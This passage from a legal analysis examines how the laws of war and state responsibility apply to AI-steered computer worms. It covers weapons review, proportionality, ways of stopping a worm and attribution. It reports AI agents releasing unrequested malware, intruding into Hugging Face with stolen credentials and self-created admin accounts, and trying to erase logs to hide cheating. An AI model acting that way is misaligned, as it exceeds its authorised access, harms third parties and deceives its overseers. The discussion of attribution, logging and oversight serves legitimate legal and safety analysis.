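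According to Schmitt, a weapon does not break Rule 105 if an unforeseeable malfunction or reconfiguration makes its effects indiscriminate in a particular attack, provided that it passed a thorough legal review. This exception fits an obscure bug in a fixed worm quite well. It is much less convincing for a model-steered worm, because its users chose a system that they know will sometimes do things nobody planned, even if they may be unable to predict a particular mistake.

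### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* points out that the article prescribes no procedure for this review, so states can decide how and when to carry it out. States do not have to disclose their reviews.

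Rule 110 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Rule 48 in the first edition) sets out two duties. Every state must ensure that the cyber means of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law of armed conflict. The rule limits the second duty, the wider Article 36 review, to parties to the Protocol because the experts disagreed over whether it is customary law. Most thought a state could meet the narrower duty without a formal review, by taking advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command. The United States has not joined the Protocol but still expects its lawyers to assess cyber weapons. According to the US *Law of War Manual*, as quoted by CCDCOE, a review would probably consider whether the weapon is "inherently indiscriminate".

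States and scholars also disagree about whether code is a weapon. The *Oslo Manual*, another restatement of the law by experts, records fundamental differences among states over terms such as "cyber means of warfare". CCDCOE describes an argument that code only sends instructions to a machine, which then causes the damage, so cyber operations are methods of warfare and never means. If this is right, states outside the Protocol may not have to review their worms, because the Tallinn experts were split over whether the narrower duty covers methods. The argument is weak for worms, because a worm's payload is made to cause damage just as a bomb is, and the chain of events inside the target makes no difference to the people harmed. Even if worms were only methods, states would still have to obey the rules against indiscriminate attacks.

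A reviewer judges a weapon by the normal use expected at the time of the review and does not have to foresee every possible misuse. Schmitt lists useful evidence, including test results, computer modelling, a description of the intended targets and the weapon's ability to distinguish them from civilian systems on the same network. A significant change to the weapon requires a new review, but minor debugging does not. In the experts' example of software that degrades an enemy radar, the review must cover both the program that affects the signal and the concealed tool that lets it run.

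### What a reviewer can test

Reviewers can examine a worm with fixed code much more thoroughly than one that a model steers. With fixed code, technicians can read the conditions that activate the payload, run the worm on a test network and move the clock forward to see whether it expires. Such a test might well have caught the failure of Stuxnet's 21-day limit.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Fixed worm | Model-steered worm |
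|---|---|---|
| How it breaks in | The code contains every method | The model may find new methods after release |
| Which machines it damages | The code contains the conditions | The model decides from what it finds on each machine |
| What the payload does | Technicians can run it on copies of the target equipment | The model may not have written it yet |
| When it stops | Technicians can test the timer | The timer is reliable only if the worm cannot change it |

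Even for fixed code, tests cannot reproduce every network the worm might reach. A worm that uses a model may also behave differently each time it runs on the same network. A reviewer could repeat a laboratory test like that of Guan and colleagues many times to estimate how often a worm attacks the wrong machine, but the estimate might be badly wrong for a foreign network with different equipment and misleading files.

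The rule that significant changes need a new review is especially hard to apply here. If the worm writes a new payload on a captured server, it has arguably created a weapon that no lawyer has reviewed. CCDCOE recognises that military units often have to adapt cyber tools in real time, and suggests placing a legal adviser close to the operators. That works when a person makes the changes and can wait for advice, but not when a worm makes them on its own as it spreads.

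One way around this difficulty is to treat the whole system as the weapon, including the model, its instructions, its tools and its ability to write code. The original review could then cover new code as part of the weapon's normal use. This is the more workable reading, but the reviewer would have to assess everything the system might reasonably be expected to write. If the worm is allowed to use any method against any machine, the reviewer could not determine whether its effects would stay within the law.

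Supporters of adaptive weapons can fairly object that reviewers have never needed to predict every outcome. The law accepts imprecise weapons, such as artillery, if their users can direct them at a target. A model-steered worm that made fewer mistakes than a fixed one in realistic tests would be better for civilians. Rejecting it because its reasoning is hard to inspect could lead an army to use something cruder.

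This objection is persuasive when the possible damage has a firm limit. A reviewer could reasonably approve a worm for a closed military network, or one with a boundary that the model cannot change, and treat the model's judgement as an extra safeguard. On an open network with no such boundary, the model's judgement would be the only protection for civilians. The evidence so far is too limited to justify relying on it, so a reviewer should refuse to approve that use.

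Article 36 binds only states, so private users do not have to carry out reviews. A volunteer hacker who wants to obey the ban on indiscriminate attacks probably has no lawyer or test network.

An unprompted release could escape review even in a well-run army. Suppose military lawyers approve an agent for mapping foreign networks and it then writes and releases a worm. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines cyber weapons by whether people use, design or intend them to cause injury or damage, so the mapping agent may never have needed a weapons review. If the release counts as the unit's attack, the unit would also struggle to show that it had directed the attack at a specific military objective, since nobody chose one. Anthropic's experiments produced malicious code that nobody had requested, so reviewers can no longer treat this possibility as remote and have good reason to test any military agent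 with hacking tools for the same behaviour before approving it.

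## How is proportionality judged when nobody knows how far the code will spread?

A worm with a military target and a favourable weapons review can still be unlawful if its users should expect it to do excessive harm to civilians. They must judge this before release by estimating how far the code will spread, and a small error in that estimate can multiply the harm many times. Uncertainty alone does not forbid a release, but if planners cannot tell whether a worm will die out or keep growing, and nothing else limits its spread, they have no sound basis for judging the expected harm acceptable.

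### The test

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The same test is customary law, and Rule 113 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Rule 51 in the first edition) applies it to cyber attacks. The test covers incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a military objective, and no advantage can justify an attack aimed at civilians.

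There is no formula for "excessive". Schmitt explains in the first edition's commentary that the test does not count dead civilians against dead soldiers. Most of the experts thought that even extensive civilian damage could be lawful if the military advantage was great enough, although the ICRC disagrees in its commentary on the Protocol. Even slight damage may be unlawful if the attacker gains almost nothing.

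The military advantage has to be substantial and fairly close in time. CCDCOE's *Proportionality* excludes gains that are solely political, psychological or economic, so a state cannot justify a worm by the chaos it will cause in the enemy's economy. Planners may, however, count the advantage of an attack as a whole. Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, expects armies to use cyber weapons mainly alongside conventional ones, as Israel reportedly did in 2007 when it neutralised Syrian air defences before bombing a nuclear reactor. If a worm shuts down the enemy's fuel depots as part of a ground attack, planners can also count the advantage they expect from the ground attack. But once the depots have shut down, further infections add nothing to that advantage and may each add to the civilian harm.

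Proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information reasonably available at the time, not on what the code actually did. In the Galić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive casualties. Releasing a worm may therefore have been lawful even if a freak event led it to wreck a hospital's computers. A reckless release may have been unlawful even if the worm soon stopped spreading.

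### What counts as civilian harm

The ICRC and the Tallinn experts hold that planners must count foreseeable indirect harm as well as direct harm. If an attack on a power grid will foreseeably cause deaths in a hospital that loses electricity, those deaths belong in the proportionality assessment. CCDCOE identifies one military manual, the US Defense Department's, that generally limits the assessment to immediate or direct harm. Most other manuals contain no such limit, and another American one, the Commander's Handbook, allows for indirect effects.

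The narrow reading, which counts only direct effects, could exclude almost all of a worm's harm. The Tallinn commentary defines direct effects as those that no intervening event or mechanism has altered, and a worm reaches its later victims through a chain of other machines. Excluding that harm makes little sense for a weapon designed to work through such chains. Schmitt's commentary counts the damage if malware aimed at a military system is likely to spread to a limited number of civilian ones. It leaves out damage from an unforeseeable transfer, for example on a portable storage device. Stuxnet spread on USB sticks, so few planners could now call that route unforeseeable.

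The Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* argues instead that launching a self-replicating virus that could randomly reach civilian systems does not cause incidental harm within the meaning of the proportionality rule. This has some appeal for a worm that picks its victims at random, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks already covers it and there is nothing to weigh. The argument is less persuasive for a worm that has a real military target but spreads beyond it, as in Schmitt's example.

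The Tallinn experts agreed that inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear do not count when judging proportionality. Loss of function can count, although states disagree about whether causing it makes an operation an attack. Austria and Costa Rica would weigh even a temporary loss.

Economic loss is harder to include in the proportionality assessment. This too depends partly on whether data is an object, since erased property records or inaccessible bank accounts may not count if damage has to be physical. Gill considers it arguable that severe data loss should count, but doubts that this is binding law yet. The US Defense Department's manual partly fills the gap with a separate principle of avoiding unnecessary inconvenience. According to Just Security, that principle applies even when there is no damage to weigh under the proportionality rule.

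### How large the harm could be

The best recent figures come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It reviews estimates for worms that encrypt or wipe data, including three scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019.

| Worm | Machines infected | Estimated economic damage |
|---|---|---|
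| WannaCry (2017) | About 230,000 | $1–4 billion |
| NotPetya (2017) | About 664,000 | About $10 billion |
| Lloyd's mildest scenario | About 30 million | $85 billion |
| Lloyd's most severe scenario | About 73 million | $193 billion |
| A worst-case worm today | No estimate | $10–150 billion |

Even the damage estimates for past worms are rough. The $10 billion figure for NotPetya rests mainly on an academic study of eight large companies and their trading partners. A second method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives $2.6 billion. Since estimates still differ by a factor of about four years after NotPetya stopped spreading, a commander should not expect a precise estimate for a worm that has not been released.

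Much of this financial loss may not count in law. The NotPetya study puts losses at $1.8 billion for the infected companies and $7.3 billion in revenue further along their supply chains. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, cleaning up the infected computers accounts for only $8 billion of the $85 billion, and most of the rest is lost productivity, lost consumption and knock-on losses at other firms. A state that counts only physical damage could ignore nearly all of it, while a state that counts loss of function would have to consider 30 million disabled computers. The totals also leave out deaths and injuries, which matter more than money under the rule. The totals indicate scale, but a planner cannot simply compare a dollar figure with a military gain.

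AI could make highly damaging worms more likely. Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of security experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. They asked how likely a worm would be to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if an openly available AI model let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write exploits powerful enough for a major worm. The median expert estimate was 41%, about 3.5 times the chance without such a model. The median superforecaster estimate was 15%, three times the chance without one. The survey took place before Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that an open model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would give hackers this ability.

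### How a small error changes the estimate

Suppose a hypothetical worm spreads from each infected machine to R others on average, and 80% of the machines it infects are civilian. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the worm dies out. One release then infects an average of 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R) machines, including the first.

| R | Average infections from one release | Civilian machines |
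|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 80 |
| Above 1 | Can grow until vulnerable machines run short | 80% of the total |

A small error in estimating how readily a worm spreads can multiply the harm by ten. Suppose an army releases its fuel-depot worm onto 50 machines. Its planners think each copy will try to infect 20 others and succeed 4.5% of the time, so R, the average number of new infections per copy, is 0.9. They expect 500 infections, 400 of them civilian, and reasonably conclude that this is not excessive for cutting off the enemy's fuel. If the true success rate is 4.95%, R is 0.99 and the worm disables 4,000 civilian machines. Some of those may be in clinics, and the same military gain may no longer justify the harm.

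At a success rate of 5.5%, R is 1.1 and the sum no longer has a limit. The worm slows down only as it runs out of machines to infect. In a simple epidemic model, where any machine can reach any other, the infected share z of the vulnerable machines satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). For an R of 1.1, that share is about 18%. If a million machines are vulnerable, the worm infects roughly 176,000, about 141,000 of them civilian. Because the planners underestimated the success rate by one percentage point, they underestimated the civilian harm by a factor of about 350.

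R is the average number of machines that each infected machine infects, so even a correct value doesn't predict how far a single release will spread. If infections happen independently and at random, about 40% of releases with an R of 0.9 never leave the first machine, while one or two in a hundred infect more than 100 machines. A few test runs with little spread are therefore weak evidence about the worst plausible outcome.

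Real networks differ from this model in ways that can help or hurt civilians. Owners respond by patching and disconnecting machines, which lowers R. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours before its kill switch slowed it, and at that rate it would have passed 70 million infections ten hours later. Halstead and Righetti think such simple extrapolations are too high, partly because defenders would have had time to react. But the civilian share may not stay at 80%, because a worm that escapes from an army's network will mostly reach civilian machines.

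With fixed code, planners can at least measure R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects, on a test network and hope the real network is similar. An adapting agent can change R after release. If a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built starts with an R of 0.9, one newly published flaw could push R above 1 a week later. An agent could also lower R if it reliably left civilian networks alone.

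### Does great uncertainty forbid a release?

The Tallinn experts disagreed about how to treat harm that might not happen. A minority would discount it by its likelihood, so that an attacker needs less military advantage to justify less likely harm. The majority would instead count harm in full if planners reasonably expect it, and ignore it if it is merely speculative.

The minority's approach may be stricter for worms than the majority's, although it sounds more lenient. Suppose the planners of the fuel-depot attack are 90% confident that R is 0.9 and think there is a 10% chance that it is 1.1. Under the majority's approach, they count 400 civilian machines if they dismiss the second possibility as speculative, but 141,000 if a 10% chance is enough to make the harm "expected". Under the minority's approach, they weight each outcome by its probability and get an average of about 14,000,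 nearly all of it from the unlikely case. The majority's figure therefore depends on how likely harm must be to count as expected, and the commentary gives no percentage.

A commander could object that war is always uncertain. The law requires only a reasonable judgement and allows a "fairly broad margin" in making it. If uncertainty alone ruled out an attack, armies could hardly use any new weapon.

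This objection is a good reason not to treat uncertainty alone as a ban. If planners know that a worm will infect between 200 and 600 civilian machines, they can weigh the higher figure against the military advantage. But the objection fails when planners don't know whether R is above or below 1 on an open network. The plausible outcomes then range from a few hundred machines to hundreds of thousands, and a reasonable commander who knows this cannot call the larger figure speculative. The release is unlawful unless the advantage would justify the larger figure too. A separate rule bans means of warfare whose effects nobody can limit, so some of these worms would be unlawful even without a proportionality assessment.

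Planners also cannot get a favourable estimate by avoiding information. Some of the Tallinn experts would have let an attacker count the benefit of not mapping a network in advance as part of the military advantage, since mapping might help the enemy to counter-attack. Most would consider that benefit only when deciding which precautions are feasible.

### Precautions before release

Article 57 requires attackers to reduce civilian harm even when the expected harm is not excessive. An army that could disable the depots with 50 civilian infections must not cause 400 merely because 400 would be proportionate. The duty extends to what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The Tallinn Manual divides this duty into seven rules, numbered 52 to 58 in the first edition and 114 to 120 in the second.

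| Rule | Duty | What it could mean for a worm |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | Take constant care to spare civilians | Watch where copies go throughout the operation, with technical experts available |
| 115 | Do everything feasible to verify targets | Map the network first, and leave out any part that nobody can identify |
| 116 | Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Compare the worm with code that does not spread, and with conventional weapons |
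| 117 | Do not launch an attack if the expected harm is excessive | Update the estimate of R until the moment of release |
| 118 | Choose the target that endangers civilians least, if the advantage is similar | Attack the depots' own network rather than the power grid that supplies it |
| 119 | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Keep a way to stop the worm, and monitor it |
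| 120 | Warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit | Rarely practical, because the enemy could patch its machines |

The choice of means offers the most protection against a mistaken estimate. Suppose the fuel-depot worm counts generations and stops copying itself after the fifth. With an R of 0.9, each starting machine leads to an average of 4.7 infections, including its own. With an R of 1.1, the average is 7.7, so the 50 starting machines produce about 385 infections instead of 176,000. Even an R of 2 gives 63 per starting machine. If such a limit is reliable, planners can judge proportionality without knowing R precisely. The limit doesn't help if the counter fails, as Stuxnet's limits on spreading did, or if an agent can rewrite the counter.

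The defending state must also, as far as feasible, separate military from civilian networks, back up important civilian data and protect civilian systems against malware. Even if it fails to do so, the attacker is still bound by the rules on proportionality and precautions, so an army cannot excuse a high reproduction number (R) by blaming hospitals for installing updates late.

### Can code that nobody can recall comply?

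Under Article 57(2)(b) and Rule 119, those who plan, approve or carry out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm will be excessive. According to Schmitt's commentary, they must monitor the attack for as long as feasible to meet this duty.

In the commentary's example, one state hides malicious code in another's military communications network before a war. When the first state moves to activate it, the code detects that the enemy has recently connected its emergency services to the same network. The attacker must then suspend the operation until it has established how much harm civilians would suffer. It can do so because the code reports back and has not yet done its damage.

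Users of a worm that cannot receive orders have no such chance. That does not automatically make releasing it unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the law does not require the impossible. Schmitt's commentary accepts that some cyber attacks are hard to monitor and requires closer scrutiny when planning them. On this reading, a state may release code it cannot recall only if it first establishes that it is very unlikely to need to recall it.

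The comparison with a shell is limited because a shell lands within moments, leaving little time for new facts to emerge. A worm may spread for weeks through networks its users have never seen, while owners connect new equipment and the agent learns new ways in. The longer the worm can run, the weaker any assurance given at the start becomes. Code that stops after an hour inside a closed military network could meet the standard, but it is hard to see how a self-adapting worm with no expiry date could do so on an open network.

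The design of the stop mechanism also matters. WannaCry's kill switch slowed the encryption of files but did not end it, perhaps partly because some firewalls and internet providers blocked copies from reaching the web address that shut them down. Designers could instead make each copy of a military worm shut down unless it regularly receives a signal to continue. Losing contact would then protect civilians instead of endangering them. The enemy could defeat such a worm by blocking the signal, but an attacker may have to accept that risk in order to keep control.

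A stop mechanism also has to take effect faster than the worm spreads. At WannaCry's rate of doubling, a unit that takes twelve hours to notice a problem, consult a lawyer and send the shutdown order could face a thousand times as many infections as when the problem began. Planners therefore need to decide before release which signs will trigger a shutdown and who can order it without further approval.

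If a military AI agent releases a worm unprompted, nobody will have estimated its effects or chosen a way to stop it. If the release counts as an attack by the unit using the agent, the unit would still have a duty to stop it as soon as it learned of the danger, but by then it might have no way to do so. A unit that gives an agent hacking tools on an enemy network should therefore plan for an accidental worm as part of its duty of constant care, for example by keeping the ability to cut the agent's connections.

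## When is a state responsible for a worm that an AI agent released?

A state is responsible for a worm if the release counts as the state's own conduct and breaks a rule that binds the state. When a military command deploys the agent, the release is the state's conduct even if nobody ordered a worm. When a private company or gang deploys it, the release usually isn't the state's conduct, and the victim's best argument is that the government failed to take reasonable steps to stop the worm. Before making either claim, the victim has to find out where the worm came from, and AI agents make that harder.

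### Tracing a worm to its source

Investigators compare an attacker's code, servers and habits with those seen in earlier operations. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, notes that security companies now share much of this work with governments, and that attackers use intermediaries and false clues to mislead investigators.

A single clue is rarely enough to show that a state was responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists the markers in the American indictment over NotPetya, including a known password-stealing routine, file-wiping code from earlier operations by the same Russian unit, and servers that overlapped with those used against the World Anti-Doping Agency in 2016. The paper also quotes the Tallinn Manual's warning that tracing an operation to a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" against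 that government, since somebody else may have taken over the computers.

AI agents weaken all of these clues. A worm that rewrites its own code need not resemble anything its owner has used before. Two worms may also behave alike only because they use the same model, so an investigator could link two unrelated gangs or mistake the model's developer for the attacker.

One operator's agents can also look like several attackers, or like a single attacker when they are working on separate tasks. In July 2026, Hugging Face described its intruder as a swarm that worked from short-lived computing environments and kept moving its control servers between public services. The agents turned out to come from several of OpenAI's test runs and to use two different models.

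Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. In between, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion within hours, but could not identify the model behind it. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *The five-day gap*, Cameron's analysis for law firms, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. The suspicion was correct, but Cameron points out that it did not amount to attribution.

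The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in a third party's account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name pointed to OpenAI, but it could also have meant that the same attacker had broken into OpenAI.

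By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. A government that had to respond that week would have had little basis for deciding whether the cause was a criminal gang, a foreign state or a test gone wrong. The answer came from the records of the operator, OpenAI, which chose to share them, whereas a hostile state would have kept them secret.

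### Agent identities and action logs

One proposed remedy is to give every agent an identity linked to whoever deployed it. A website or company network could then check the identity before letting the agent in, and report it if something went wrong. This would work best for unprompted releases. If the logistics company's agent carried its identity into a customer's network, the customer would know within minutes whom to call.

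Agent identities are much less useful if agents share or can steal them. Many of OpenAI's research tasks used the same credential for an internal software service, so the credential alone did not show which agent had made a request. The agents also found credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems. An identity scheme would therefore need credentials that an agent cannot copy, forge or give to another agent.

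Another proposal would require operators to log their agents' instructions and actions. These logs could show whether a person asked for a worm, which matters a great deal for legal attribution. Agents must not be able to change or delete the logs, because OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitoring tools used.

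For military agents, the most useful log is the record of who authorised the deployment and within what limits. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations. The committee could question the officials who reviewed the deployment and publish a censored summary. This would make it harder for a government to invent or lose the record later. But at most one of the six national oversight bodies the paper examined could lawfully receive such a notice today, and a foreign victim would still see only the summary.

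Agent identities and logs help little when people run models privately. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that users can run an open model on their own equipment without the provider's permission or observation. They can also turn off logging and remove any identity from the software. Websites could refuse to deal with agents that have no identity, but that would not stop a worm, which breaks in without permission. These schemes would help trace careless companies and some customers of commercial services, but would do little against a state or gang that wants to hide.

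### Which releases count as a state's conduct

Even a victim that knows exactly who released a worm may be unable to hold a state responsible. The rules come from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, show that states and courts regularly treat the ones on attribution as customary law. Five of them matter most for worms:

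- **Article 4:** a state answers for its organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence services.
- **Article 5:** it answers for other bodies when they use governmental powers that its law has given them.
- **Article 7:** it answers for both even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided that they act in an official capacity.
- **Article 8:** it answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
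- **Article 11:** it answers for other conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The articles leave open how much proof a victim needs. Chen and colleagues, a team of Chinese and European lawyers, disagreed on this. The Chinese members thought the accusing state should generally have to produce the evidence, even in a dispute that never reaches a court. The European members expected the accusing state to support its claim, but thought a formal burden of proof should apply only in courts and tribunals.

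A military command is the simplest case. If a cyber unit tells its agent to disable the enemy's fuel depots with a worm, the release is the state's conduct under Article 4. If the unit asked only for a map of the network and the agent released a worm anyway, the relevant rule is Article 7. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. The officer's state is still responsible. It would make little sense for a state to be responsible for an officer who disobeys orders but not for the officer's software when it does something nobody ordered.

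A state's responsibility for a contractor's agent depends on the legal basis for the contractor's work. A security company that national law or a formal mandate empowers to defend government networks may fall under Article 5. If it does, the state is responsible when the company's agent goes too far in defending those networks and releases a worm abroad. An ordinary contractor with no governmental powers falls under Article 8, and the state is not responsible when that contractor goes beyond its instructions. Two governments could therefore bear different responsibility for the same mistake by the same software because they drafted their contracts differently.

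It is even harder to determine whether a state is responsible for the acts of a hacker group it backs. Chatham House explains that a state does not become responsible by tolerating a group, gently encouraging it or giving it money. These relationships also change, so an assessment made three years ago may no longer be right. For example, Russia's defence ministry now directly oversees many African operations that the Wagner Group, a private military company, used to run.

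When an AI company acts alone, none of the first four articles attributes its conduct to the state. A licence, a tax break or an unrelated government contract does not make the company's research a state operation. The government could still adopt the release under Article 11, but it would have to do so clearly and at a high level. President Putin's 2017 remark that patriotic Russian hackers might have interfered in American elections was probably not enough. Some of the Tallinn commentary suggests that a state can also adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to protect it. A government that found a private worm useful and defended its control servers against foreign shutdown attempts could therefore become responsible for it.

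| Who deployed the agent | Worm released on purpose | Worm released unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Military command | State's conduct (Article 4) | State's conduct (Articles 4 and 7) |
| Contractor using governmental powers | State's conduct (Article 5) | State's conduct (Articles 5 and 7) |
| Ordinary contractor | State's conduct if the state instructed, directed or controlled it (Article 8) | Usually not, unless the instructions were broad enough to include it |
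| State-backed group | The same test, which is often hard to meet | Very unlikely |
| AI company acting alone | Not the state's, unless the state adopts it (Article 11) | Not the state's, unless the state adopts it |

### Effective control

The leading test for control under Article 8 comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government and committed serious abuses. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses. Financing and equipping the rebels, choosing their targets and planning their campaign as a whole was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred.

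According to Chen and colleagues, a state has effective control if it controls the specific operation from start to finish and keeps the power to make it fail. Their example, taken from the Tallinn Manual, is a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches the intended victims.

Suppose an intelligence service gives a hacker group money, an agent and a list of foreign companies, and the agent attacks the companies with a worm. On the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, this support is not enough to establish that the state had effective control of the attack. The case for effective control is much stronger if the service also approves the release and runs the worm's model on its own server, because it can then stop the operation at any time.

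A worm that carries its own model is a harder case, because nobody may be able to stop it after release. If the service controlled the release, the state should still be responsible for the spread, even though the service could argue that it never controlled the spread. The spread results from an operation the state controlled, and a state should not escape responsibility by choosing a weapon it cannot recall.

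Some lawyers would also apply the looser test of "overall control" here, which courts use to decide whether a conflict is international. Chen and colleagues accept that it may suit cyber operations better, since states often arrange their involvement to stay just below the stricter threshold of "effective control". But they think it is too early to say that the law has changed, and the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have endorsed effective control in their national positions. Many hacker groups are also too loosely organised to meet the overall control test.

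### Does autonomy make a difference?

Malik and colleagues argue that lawyers apply Article 8 too readily when a state uses an autonomous system. If a military command deploys the system, Article 4 applies, regardless of who or what carried out the final act. They are right about attribution, because asking whether the army had effective control of its own agent would give states a reason to supervise their agents less.

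Some scholars would treat a fully autonomous weapon as a kind of state organ if it could change its own operating rules. Article 7 would then apply to the agent directly. Treating the agent as an organ seems unnecessary, because the officers who deploy it are already organs, and doing so could encourage them to blame the machine.

A state might instead accept that the release was its conduct and plead *force majeure*. Article 23 excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to comply, unless the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A worm that nobody expected the agent to write might count as an unforeseen event, but a state whose unit gave the agent hacking tools and access to foreign networks will struggle to show that it neither caused the situation nor accepted the risk, especially now that agents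 have produced malware unasked in experiments.

Autonomy still matters under Article 4. It can make a case harder to prove, because there may be no order for investigators to find. It also affects whether the state broke a rule, since some rules depend on what the state was trying to achieve. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* similarly concludes that autonomy raises few new legal questions but makes violations more likely, because the effects are harder to predict.

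Responsibility can also arise before anyone deploys an agent. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state breaks its obligations if it fails to ensure that the military AI it develops or buys complies with international law. On this view, a victim could object both to the worm and to the army's failure to test its agent. A responsible state may also have to promise that the wrong won't happen again, which could mean withdrawing or redesigning the agent.

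Under Article 8, autonomy makes a larger difference because it adds a step between the state's instruction and the worm. The state gives the group a task, the group gives its agent a goal, and the agent chooses the method. If the state asked the group to disrupt a foreign railway by any available means, a worm that does so falls within the instruction. Chen and colleagues note that instructions need not be particularly detailed. But a worm falls outside the instruction if the state asked only for a list of the railway's suppliers, and the state will then probably not be responsible.

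The extra link does not always favour the state. A government can switch off a model running on its own servers, a power it does not have over a human hacker. If its own officers operate the agent for the group, Article 4 covers their part in the operation and the victim may not need Article 8. Autonomy therefore changes little about attribution under Article 4 and much under Article 8, but who supplies and runs the model also matters.

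### Which peacetime rules a worm can break

For a state to be responsible, the worm's release must be attributable to it and must also breach one of its international obligations. In peacetime, the main rules the release could breach are those on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force.

Sovereignty is the rule that best fits worms. Most states that recognise sovereignty as a separate rule would accept that a foreign government breaks it by causing physical damage on another state's territory, and many would include a serious loss of function. The usual test is the effect, so a worm that a military's AI agent released unprompted could breach the rule even though nobody meant it to spread. States disagree about whether the rule exists, which Britain denies, and whether intrusion alone breaks it. Governments might therefore disagree about whether a worm that only copies itself to foreign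 office computers is lawful.

The ban on intervention is less controversial but narrower. A state must not coerce another in matters that the other is free to decide, such as its elections or foreign policy. Chatham House notes that several states would apply this ban to interference with voting systems. Using a worm to shut down a country's election computers is a clear example if the aim is to change the result, but not if the shutdown is accidental, because it is hard to coerce a government unintentionally.

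All states accept the ban on the use of force, but they disagree about what counts as force. The Tallinn experts compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional force. A worm that wrecks a power station's turbines could qualify, while one that fills networks with traffic for an afternoon would not. Worms like NotPetya, which cause enormous economic loss but little physical damage, fall between these cases. Some governments are willing to treat the worst of them as uses of force, but there is no general agreement.

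### Due diligence

These rules bind only states, so a private gang's worm, or one that a company's agent releases unprompted, usually doesn't breach them. A victim state can still argue that the government of the country where the worm originated failed in its duty of due diligence. This argument doesn't require proof that the government controlled anyone involved.

The duty goes back to the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949, without finding that it had laid the mines, because they could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not let others use its territory in ways that it knows violate another state's rights.

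Rules 6 and 7 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* apply the due diligence principle to cyber operations. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence to keep its territory, and cyber infrastructure under its control, from being used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* reports that the manual's experts unanimously considered the principle binding law, and describes it as a duty to make an effort rather than to guarantee a result. The principle does not include a general duty of prevention.

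The threshold of serious consequences would exclude many worms. Foreign governments have no claim if the logistics company's update script only annoys a few customers in their countries, but they might have one if it stops hospital computers in three countries.

### What a government has to know

A state breaches the duty only if it knew about the operation or, on a wider view, should have known. In Corfu Channel, the court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters, but it was willing to infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence. Under the African Union's common position, which CCDCOE quotes, knowledge is not presumed either, but the duty covers operations that a state "knows or should have known" about. Ireland also thinks it can be enough that a state ought to have been aware.

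This wider view matters for AI agents, because an operator may not know what its agents are doing, let alone tell the government. OpenAI did not link its own alerts to Hugging Face until 20 July. It would be unreasonable to expect the American government to have made the connection earlier.

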